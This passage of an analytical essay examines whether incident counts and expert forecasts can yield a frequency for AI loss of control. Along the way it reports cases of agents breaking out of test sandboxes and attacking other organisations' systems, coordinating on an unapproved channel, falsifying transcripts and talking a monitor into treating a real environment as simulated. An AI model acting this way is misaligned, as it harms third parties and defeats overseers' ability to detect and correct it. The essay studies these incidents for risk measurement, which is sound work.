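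Missing information is especially easy to overlook. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI systems that check clinical notes. One system ranked a flawed note below its correct version about 89% of the time when the flaw was something written in the note, but only slightly more often than chance when the flaw was an omission. Human reviewers may also struggle with omissions, which leave no text to object to, so testers should plant omissions and report their detection rate separately.

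Reviewers would also have more reason to stay alert if one proposal in 20 contained a planted error than if real errors turned up once in 10,000. Planted errors don't adapt to the reviewer either, but an AI system might learn which failures people notice. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could keep its problematic behaviour there.

Planted errors are also a poor test of whether an organisation acts on objections. Managers who approve the test know that some objections will be correct, and they lose nothing by agreeing with those. A real objection might delay a launch or reopen thousands of closed cases. To find out how managers respond to real objections, the agency would need to record each one its caseworkers raise, have someone outside the management team judge later whether it was right, and check whether the decision changed. If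 40 objections turned out to be right and managers had acted on two of them, better reviewers would make little difference.

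## Whether counts of AI incidents can give a rate

System-level loss of control happens at a particular time and place, so people can count events of this kind much as they count floods. Dividing that count by the number of runs in which such an event could have happened would give a frequency, so there is a case that risk models can already include at least this kind of loss of control.

Anyone counting incidents can also use an existing definition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026. Under the guidance, a control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, but not if the main cause was an attacker who tricked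 the agent. An event that only created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident is a near miss.

There were many incidents to count in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in internal security tests got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. In July they broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unapproved channel and about 700 of them joined the attack.

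Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) lists similar disclosures by Meta and Google. It also quotes a United Nations scientific panel, which called the Hugging Face attack one of "the clearest real-world warnings yet" that humans could lose control of AI.

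### Ten runs in 122

The clearest count with a denominator comes from the *Incident Report* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI ran a security challenge 122 times across seven models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. That is 8.2% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%.

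AISI's figures imply large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The 8% therefore reflects the mix of models that AISI happened to test. The confidence interval is also too narrow because it treats the runs as independent, even though one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

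Even the number of incidents, the rate's numerator, is open to dispute. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 runs, traced most of them to a single line of activity by one agent, and declared one security incident. Those few days could therefore be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs or one incident.

At Anthropic, the uncertainty is in the denominator. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and reported three incidents. That is one incident per 47,000 transcripts. It then discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, including those of a fourth incident, so it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is one per 120 million transcripts.

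The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, but Claude had not become safer in between. Most of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access, such as a web address. Counting only the 9.2 million that did gives one incident per 2.3 million transcripts.

### How escapes build up over repeated attempts

A rate per run also doesn't show how many chances the agent had to break out in each run. An agent that can try 100 times has more chances than one that can try five times. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) proposes a model that accounts for this.

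In the model, an attempt ends the run if the agent completes the task within its limits, stops safely by declaring the task impossible or asking a human for help, or escapes, meaning that one of its actions takes effect outside its limits. Otherwise the run continues, even if the agent tried something outside its limits and the environment blocked it. The number of attempts allowed, K, is the exposure.

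The chance of an escape within K attempts is

F(K) = Σ eₜ × (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over attempts t from 1 to K. Here eₜ is the chance of an escape at attempt t if the run is still going, and hₜ is the chance that the run ends at that attempt for any reason. If neither chance changes from one attempt to the next, the formula becomes

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of completing its task and a 1% chance of escaping on each attempt, and never stops safely. Over ten attempts, its chance of escaping is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about 9.1% (Bouke gives 9.2%). With unlimited attempts it would be 50%.

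If the task were impossible, the same agent would eventually escape, because nothing else could end the run. Adding a 9% chance of a safe stop at each attempt would limit its total chance of escape to 10%, so recording safe stops is as important as recording escapes.

The chance of an escape at each attempt is itself a product:

e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits, and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. One agent could have an escape rate of 1% because it tries in one of every 100 runs and meets no barrier. Another could have the same rate because it tries in half its runs and a barrier stops 98% of those tries. If someone misconfigured the barrier and everything got through, the second agent's escape rate would rise to 50%.

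In experiments that Bouke cites, models attempted prohibited actions much more often than they succeeded. In one, a model tried in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In another, a model tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. Bouke acknowledges that the agent's part can't be fully separated from the environment's, because what an agent tries depends partly on which actions it finds available.

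The chance that at least one agent escapes rises with the number of agents. Ten independent agents like the one in the first example would have a 62% chance of at least one escape. This calculation assumes independence, so it does not hold if agents share what they find, as they did in both the OpenAI and the AISI incidents.

### What the published records leave out

To see whether anyone could estimate these chances, Bouke audited 22 incidents and 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment permitted an effect outside the agent's limits. The other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside the test.

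Developers write incident reports when something gets through a barrier, and the reports don't count the attempts that barriers stopped, so the 91% figure doesn't show how often barriers fail. Nine of the 22 reports also leave it unclear whether the agent could have completed its task legitimately.

Thirteen reports state that the agent carried on instead of stopping, and five don't mention stopping. In one incident, a Claude model tried to abort its task, but the abort command didn't work, and the model tried to give up seven more times. A simple count would treat this incident the same as one in which the agent never tried to stop.

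The evaluations have more data but rarely the right combination:

| What the evaluation recorded | Evaluations out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Escapes or violations of the task's specification | 87 |
| Safe stops as a separate outcome | 26 |
| Both of these | 20 |
| Blocked attempts separately from successful ones, at least in part | 23 |
| Running out of attempts separately from failing, at least in part | 20 |
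| Everything needed to estimate the full model | 0 |

The evaluations also used 17 different units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of running time. Converting a 1% chance of escape per tool call into a chance per minute requires knowing how many calls an agent makes in a minute.

Bouke designed both the model and the audit, so the audit checks for what the model needs. Two readers of the incident reports agreed only 55% of the time on whether the task was feasible, mostly because one inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown". But the main finding is robust, because even when Bouke resolved every doubtful answer in the evaluations' favour, no evaluation with step-by-step records had everything the model needs.

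Incomplete records can still support comparisons. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face attack, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unapproved channel. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The total number of tasks discussed cancels out, so a developer doesn't need to know it, or how often agents escape, to conclude that impossible tasks deserve attention first.

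### Who counts, and under what conditions

Calculating a worldwide frequency from incident counts requires the total number of agent runs. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. Someone who runs an open model on a home computer doesn't send the transcripts to the model's developer, so both the escapes and the uneventful runs go uncounted. Even for the Hugging Face attack, METR gives the number of agents launched only as "tens of thousands", which leaves the share that attacked uncertain. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents but 0.8% of 90,000.

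Publicly known incidents are a selected sample. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when a newspaper asked. It adds that no breakout has clearly met the threshold for compulsory reporting under the state laws. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief from September 2026, cites California officials who said that the Hugging Face attack fell below their state's threshold. A risk model based only on compulsory state reports might therefore put the 2026 frequency of such incidents at zero.

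Voluntary disclosure also distorts when incidents appear to happen. Eight of Bouke's 22 incidents became public in September 2026, but none of the eight happened that month. OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment that month and revealed six more incidents (Wheatley 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). A plot of incidents by disclosure date would therefore show a surge caused partly by better reporting. The total also depends on how an analyst groups events. Bouke's audit lists the cases in METR's Frontier Risk Report in a single row, although the report contains dozens of incidents, according to The Decoder.

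Some escapes go unnoticed. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months with no real alerts at the highest severity. Zero events in 30 million sessions would normally imply a rate below about one in ten million sessions. But OpenAI wasn't running such monitors on the evaluations behind the July attack. An OpenAI team had seen some of the unapproved communication in late May, but the people handling security in early July didn't recognise its significance.

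Better monitors may also miss incidents. Anthropic found that one of its new types of monitor would have missed its most serious incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues more generally that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI's capabilities.

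Rates from tests are hard to apply to ordinary use. AISI gave its agents open internet access and had the developers' security filters switched off to test the limits of what the models could do. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also made it appear that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. If AISI's 8% rate applied to the 50 to 100 million transcripts that agents produce each week on Anthropic's main internal platform, at least 4 million of them would contain an unsanctioned attack. Anthropic's much larger scan found no sign of attacks on that scale.

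Small changes to a test's set-up can greatly change its results. OpenAI found that agents' propensity to compromise infrastructure in one test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public product. In *The Missing Boundary*, a study that Bouke cites, escape rates ranged from 0% to 55% across four conditions, depending on whether the researchers had weakened the agents' constraints and whether an unsafe action was available.

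Dividing AISI's 8% by 100 would not give a deployment rate, because the factor of 100 comes from another company's models on another task and doesn't account for how many users give agents impossible tasks. Models may also behave differently when they think their environment isn't real. When Anthropic recreated its most serious incident as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models took it only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these rates could be too high for real settings. They could also be too low if a model behaves better because it suspects a test.

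### From an escape to a loss

Suppose developers overcame all these difficulties and found that agents escape once in every million runs. If people ran agents a billion times a year, a risk model would predict 1,000 escapes a year. To estimate loss of human control from that number, the model would still need an equivalent of the vulnerability curve that converts wind speed into damage, and nobody has one.

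The incidents so far show how hard that line would be to draw. In the AISI tests, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no real-world harm. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the government processed. Hugging Face lost exclusive control of some of its servers for several days, which was serious for the company, but no one clearly lost a lasting say over their own life.

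The number of escapes doesn't measure how much control people have lost. A thousand escapes like these might leave people's control over society almost unchanged, while a single escape could matter much more if an agent gained lasting control over something people depend on.

People can also lose control of an AI that never escapes. The benefits agency's AI stays within its permissions when it settles 800,000 claims, so its escape rate is zero, but 94% of decisions are unsupervised.

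A risk model could treat an escape as the first step towards a larger loss of control. The agent might then go undetected, gain resources, resist shutdown and finally displace people from important decisions. The 2026 incidents provide some evidence about the early steps. For example, OpenAI's agents kept going for days before the company's security team realised what was happening. There are no counts for the last step, so a modeller would have to estimate its probability by judgement.

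### The comparison with aviation

Defenders of counting can answer that aviation safety also began with reports of individual accidents and close calls. Bouke notes that the UN panel called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, gives older precedents. Insurers funded Lloyd's Register to find out which ships were likely to sink, decades before governments regulated shipping. In 1894, fire insurers funded a laboratory to test electrical devices. Neely sees the same pattern in the response to an October 2026 incident, in which an AI testing firm's agents attacked another organisation's website. Both organisations published accounts of the incident in November, though no regulator required them to.

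The comparison is a good reason to collect reports, especially of near misses. Hoefer argues that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, rather than what failed once in an accident. GovAI wants compulsory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would make a large difference because only one of Bouke's 22 incidents happened in deployment.

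Aviation accident rates depend on investigators who examine serious accidents and on records of how many flights took place. Pilots and others have also sent voluntary reports to a system run by NASA since 1976, but NASA warns that the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common it is. Crashes are also hard to hide, and the deaths and damage they cause are themselves losses, so analysts don't need a separate rule to convert crashes into losses.

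AI developers could supply much of the missing exposure data, because they already log their agents' work. For each model and type of task, they could publish the number of runs, attempts, safe stops, blocked attempts and escapes. Bouke also wants every incident report to state whether the agent could have completed its task legitimately, whether it had a way to stop, what let the action through, how many agents took part, and when the event happened, was discovered and became public. With these records, a developer could report escapes per million runs for one model doing one kind of work, much as an airline can report engine failures per million flight hours.

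Developers have reasons not to publish incident data. A company that searches its logs more thoroughly will find more incidents and may look less safe than a competitor that barely searches. Hoefer points out that a candid report can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. GovAI therefore proposes testing safe harbour arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports.

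## Whether expert judgement can supply a probability

Incident counts exist for the early stages of a possible loss of control, but not for the final stages. Estimating the probability of the whole sequence therefore currently requires asking experts what they believe or building a model from their beliefs. Both methods produce a subjective probability, and people disagree about whether it is good enough to act on.

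### The case for estimating now

Governments can't avoid deciding how much to spend on preventing a loss of control, since spending nothing is also a decision. Suppose a $1 billion programme would halve the chance of a loss of control that would cost $1 trillion. A government that weighed only expected costs should pay if it estimated that chance at more than 0.2%. If it refuses, it is acting as though the chance were lower, even if no official has named a figure.

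When an expert describes a risk in words, readers have to guess the probability. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". One reader may take "meaningful" to be 1% and another 30%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, lists an earlier estimate of 46% from Christiano. A reader who thinks that number is too high can at least ask which outcome it covers, by what date, and what evidence would change it.

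People can also check explicit numbers against each other. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, written while she worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, imagines a sceptic who gives existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction or something comparably permanent) a chance of one in a million. The sceptic would raise this to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, and gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe already makes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman doesn't mention this, but it helps her case, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

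Other fields use expert judgement where records are lacking. Catastrophe modellers rely on it for the rarest losses, and Murray and colleagues ask experts how AI would change the inputs to their cyber model. Hickman draws a parallel with nuclear war, where forecasters have only one wartime use and several close calls to learn from. They can still usefully ask how much a particular move, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, would change the odds.

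### A model that gives 12.8%

A risk assessment posted on Preprints.org in June 2026 uses a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool in industrial safety, rather than asking only for a single number. The diagram places the event that engineers want to avoid in the centre, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and barriers on both sides that may interrupt the sequence. In this assessment, the central event is humans losing control over advanced AI by 2070.

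| Threat | Chance that it arises | Chance that each barrier fails | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system rapidly improves itself | 15% | 60%, 40%, 45% | 1.6% |
| An AI system gathers power and resources | 18% | 50%, 55%, 40% | 2.0% |
| An AI system deceives its developers | 20% | 60%, 50%, 45% | 2.7% |
| An AI system's values become impossible to correct | 12% | 55%, 50%, 45% | 1.5% |
| An AI system defeats attempts to shut it down | 14% | 65%, 60%, 40% | 2.2% |
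| People use AI as a weapon | 10% | 45%, 55% | 2.5% |

Each threat contributes its chance of arising multiplied by the chance that all its barriers fail. For the first threat, that is 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45, or 1.6%. The model treats the threats as mutually exclusive and adds their contributions, which gives about 12.4%.

Every input also has a low and a high value, such as 10% and 20% for the first threat's chance of arising. A computer recalculated the total 1,000 times, drawing a new value for each input each time. The median total was 12.8%, slightly above the sum from the table because some of the ranges extend further up than down. The middle 90% of the totals lay between 11.3% and 14.4%.

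This interval is narrow because the computer drew every input independently, though the assessment presents the narrowness as a sign of robustness. Suppose each of the six threats has a one-in-three chance of a low draw. All six will be low together in only one simulation in 729, and in most of the others high draws will offset low ones. Real errors are unlikely to cancel like this because all six threats depend on how capable AI becomes, so experts who have overestimated one have probably overestimated the rest. The model also lists alignment techniques as a barrier against three of the threats but draws a separate failure rate for each threat, so the same techniques can be strong against one threat and weak against another in a single simulation.

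The assessment's sensitivity test varies the six threats together. The total is 8.2% when all six are at their low values and 17.9% when all six are at their high values, a range three times as wide as the published interval. If the barriers' failure rates also rose and fell with the threats, the same inputs would give a 90% interval of about 6% to 23%.

The central estimate would also be higher if the barriers tended to fail together. The model multiplies their failure rates as if they failed independently, but an AI system that could fool its monitors might also get past its other safeguards. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their individual rates allow, the total would be about 38%.

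The inputs are hard to defend. The assessment took them from published work, often noting that there is "no direct quote" for a figure. It bases the 18% for power-gathering partly on a survey in which researchers' median estimate of extinction risk was 5%, and cites other estimates of overall AI risk to support its failure rate for alignment techniques. It then notes that its result agrees with expert estimates, but this is weak evidence because some of the same estimates went into the model. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which splits the risk into four component probabilities, found no case of anyone asking experts for those four.

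In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence, but warns that averages mislead when the component probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The bow-tie model, by contrast, excluded that kind of doubt before the simulation began, because its threats had ranges as narrow as 10% to 20%.

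The assessment makes a plainer error about severity. It reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, describes this as the severity if control is lost, and concludes that mitigation is effective in most scenarios. But its formula multiplies the severity of each consequence by the chance that humans lose control and the consequence then follows. The 1.85 therefore already includes the 12.8%. The severity once control is lost would be

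1.85 / 0.128 ≈ 14.5

on a scale that ends at 10. The figure can exceed the scale because the model adds up six consequences that may happen together. On its central inputs, a loss of control would lead to an average of 1.6 of them, each with a severity between 7 and 10. If the consequences were independent, at least one would follow about 85% of the time, so the model's own numbers point to mitigation usually failing.

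Correcting the arithmetic would still not produce a measure of lost control. The severity scores are ranked grades, which cannot be averaged under Srivastava's method, and one consequence, scored 10, covers human marginalisation, disempowerment and extinction together.

### Extinction, disempowerment or 50 deaths

Surveys have also combined extinction and disempowerment in a single question. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

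Researchers who answer 5% can hold quite different beliefs. One might give extinction a 5% probability and rule out disempowerment without extinction. Another might give extinction 0.1% and disempowerment without extinction 4.9%. A risk model that counted deaths would need each researcher's probability of extinction, and a model of lost control would need their probability of disempowerment without extinction, but the survey recorded only the total.

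The previous year's survey, which had a response rate of 17%, showed how much the wording could matter. The median was 10% among respondents whose question named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and 5% among those asked about AI in general. These medians are inconsistent, because catastrophe from one cause can't be more likely than catastrophe from any cause. But different people answered the two versions, and the middle of the distribution lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. A small difference between the groups could therefore double the median, so a twofold gap between two surveys may mean very little.

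People who repeat these numbers also tend to leave out disempowerment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that people define "doom" differently, yet it describes the 14.4% mean from another question in the 2023 survey simply as extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei put the chance of AI going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. AI could go that wrong without causing human extinction, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) presents a 25% estimate from Amodei as the chance of human extinction.

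The institute, which studies how well people forecast, has tried to improve on surveys by giving participants time and reasons to think. Hadshar describes its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions. The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The groups differed in more than expertise, since 42% of the domain experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Among the general public, changing the phrasing of the question moved the median estimate of existential risk from 5% to one in 15 million.

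A later project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for questions whose answers would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group ended up putting the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project and could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the more than 160-fold gap. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that unequal familiarity with AI safety ideas explains part of the disagreement among AI experts generally. Some of those experts see AI as a controllable tool, while others see it as an uncontrollable agent.

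The newest panels mostly ask about specified harms. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts anonymously rated risks and revised their ratings over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, which shows the average ratings, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm. An average of 10 points for catastrophe could mean that everyone gave it 10, or that one expert in ten gave it 100 and the others nothing.

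Catastrophe in that study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. An expert who assigned points to catastrophe for lost human agency could have had any of these in mind. The 18 estimates also can't be added. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they always occurred together.

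The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the latest results from its standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answered in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters' median was 70% and the public's 35%. Asked whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the experts gave a median of 2% for 2050, with 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly.

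In September 2026 the institute began asking four leading AI models similar questions. Their median forecast for the same kind of catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, and their answers also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%. They forecast "AI-enabled human disempowerment" separately, which is an improvement on the 2023 wording.

| Who answered | Outcome | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
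| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2050 | 2% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2050 | 6% |

The same panel gave both the 62% and the 2% within the same few weeks. Any of these numbers could appear in a headline as the chance of an AI catastrophe, but only the first row includes disempowerment, which can't be separated from the other outcomes in that row.

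Even careful forecasters can misstate what they asked. The panel's experts were asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress when 2030 came. Their average answer was 23%, which an earlier report from the panel described as the chance the average expert gave to "rapid" progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that these are different questions. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", and the rest something slower, would have given "rapid" no chance of winning the vote. The institute corrected its wording after the criticism.

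### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Some critics think better wording would not be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a probability has no authority unless a method supports it. Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers have counted thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no theory of that kind, so Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think governments need a firmer basis for policy, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept.

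Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions, which would normally help in judging their estimates, cannot reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that this person was worse than a perfect forecaster under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

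That conclusion is too strong. Very few events in the thought experiment are rare enough to reveal the habit, but a tester could ask only about rare events. If the forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happened, the tester could be about 95% confident that 1% was too high on average. Their other objection still holds, because a forecaster who was good at predicting dam failures and coups might have no particular skill at predicting whether people lose control of AI.

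They also suspect that the estimates are biased upwards. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting it. Scoring rules can add to the bias. A forecaster who gives equal weight to 0.01% and 10% gets the best expected score by reporting about 5%, which hides that half of the forecaster's belief lies near zero.

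Hickman replies that disagreement and revision are part of what makes forecasting useful. In December 2021, while commentators were arguing about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, Metaculus users put the chance at 34%. Their estimate rose to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast would have guided policymakers better than the conflicting headlines. But the invasion question was settled within weeks, and forecasters were watching troops gather. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting for geopolitics, so the example supports Hickman's general case for forecasting more than her case about AI.

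Numbers are not always clearer than words. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her probability of doom was only 15%. Yet IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", a level that would normally trigger mandatory mitigation. Under such a rule, it matters a great deal whether an estimate of 10% is well founded or a guess.

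The sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor themselves rely on a judgement about probability when they call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so uncertain, and Hickman asks how large the increase would be. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This rule is reasonable for a ban on releasing open models, which would do a lot of harm to people who did nothing wrong, but it is much less persuasive as an argument against requiring a few large developers to report incidents.

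Another reader raised a problem for both sides, which is that an estimate is useful for deciding what to do only if it comes with a statement of what people are assumed to do already. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth and everyone expected engineers to deflect it, the chance of an impact would be near zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. The asteroid risk can be estimated with human action left out, but AI risk can't, because people build the systems and try to make them controllable as part of making a good product. The 272 experts answered on the assumption that companies and governments carry on with existing practices, so their estimates at least have a stated baseline. The AI Impacts question didn't include one, so one researcher may have assumed strict regulation and another none.

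Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more emphasis on how much could change because of AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research, as an early warning, and want society to become more resilient to AI risks. Both proposals fit Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier advice to choose policies that help across a wide range of possible risks, and to forecast milestones and measurable effects instead of extinction.

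Hickman also wants people to forecast nearer events and to lose credibility when they are wrong. One of the 2026 panel's questions comes fairly close to loss of control and will have a definite answer. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index now classifies two of the world's ten largest economies as authoritarian. The median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least four will be classified that way by 2040. But the question is about how people govern one another, so a country whose ministers signed whatever an AI system drafted might still count as a democracy.

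## Why none of the measures yet yields a frequency

Estimating how often a river will flood a town requires six things: a definition of a flood, a record of past floods, the number of years and houses the record covers, a curve that converts water depth into damage, a river that behaves roughly as it did before, and later floods to check the estimate against.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that established fields can meet requirements like these because institutions developed ways to count harm. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that let doctors identify and count cases of liver damage. For the most advanced AI, they say, analysts can't even list everything that might go wrong.

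The history of medicine suggests that a missing frequency can be a temporary problem. How temporary depends on which requirements are missing:

| What a frequency needs | Unsupervised decision share | Reversibility | Concentration of decision power | What people can still achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defined event | No. It is a level with no agreed threshold | Partly. A failed attempt to take work back is an event, but few functions have a time limit | Partly. A board can date the vote that gave an AI system a veto, but informal power has no such date | Partly. Researchers have defined events within single conversations, but not within a person's life |
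| A record of past events | Recent logs from a few AI products | No register of attempts | Minutes of separate boards | Conversations with one company's AI |
| Known exposure | No count of all consequential decisions | No list of delegated functions | Known for formal bodies only | Known for conversations only |
| A rule from cause to loss | No. Delegation can reduce people's control or increase it | A rough one, from staff numbers and training rates | Exact for votes, missing for advice | Only in models and simulations |
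| Stable conditions | No. A new default setting can remove many human checks at once | No. Skills may fade, and nobody knows how fast | Voting rules are fairly stable, but the use of AI around them isn't | No. New models and habits change the rate |
| A way to check the answer | Planted errors test today's level | Drills test the first few days | Randomly varied advice tests influence over small decisions | Comparing what people wanted with what they got, one service at a time |

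The answers are best for the narrowest cases, such as one board or one product. Better record-keeping could fill in the rows on records and exposure, just as AI companies could publish the missing denominators for incidents, but it would not define the event or stop conditions from changing. The tests in the last row are useful, but they measure current conditions, so none of them could confirm a forecast that control will be lost once in 50 years.

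### From a level to an event

The unsupervised share, the concentration of power and the range of goals people can attain are all state variables, so there are no events to count until someone chooses a threshold.

A threshold set by convention isn't necessarily a problem. Swiss Re chose 20 deaths as its threshold for natural disasters, but if it had chosen 25, a model could still add up the deaths in smaller disasters. The threshold matters much more for an unsupervised share, because nobody knows how much worse 71% is than 69%. A model that counts crossings of a 70% threshold therefore records no loss below 70% and the same loss for every share above it.

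The count also depends on how often someone measures the share. Suppose monthly readings are 69%, 71%, 69%, 72%, 68% and 71%. The share has crossed 70% from below three times, but someone who took only the first and last readings would count one crossing. Analysts could sensibly agree to count a crossing only if the share stays above 70% for a year, but that is another convention, and changing it would change the frequency.

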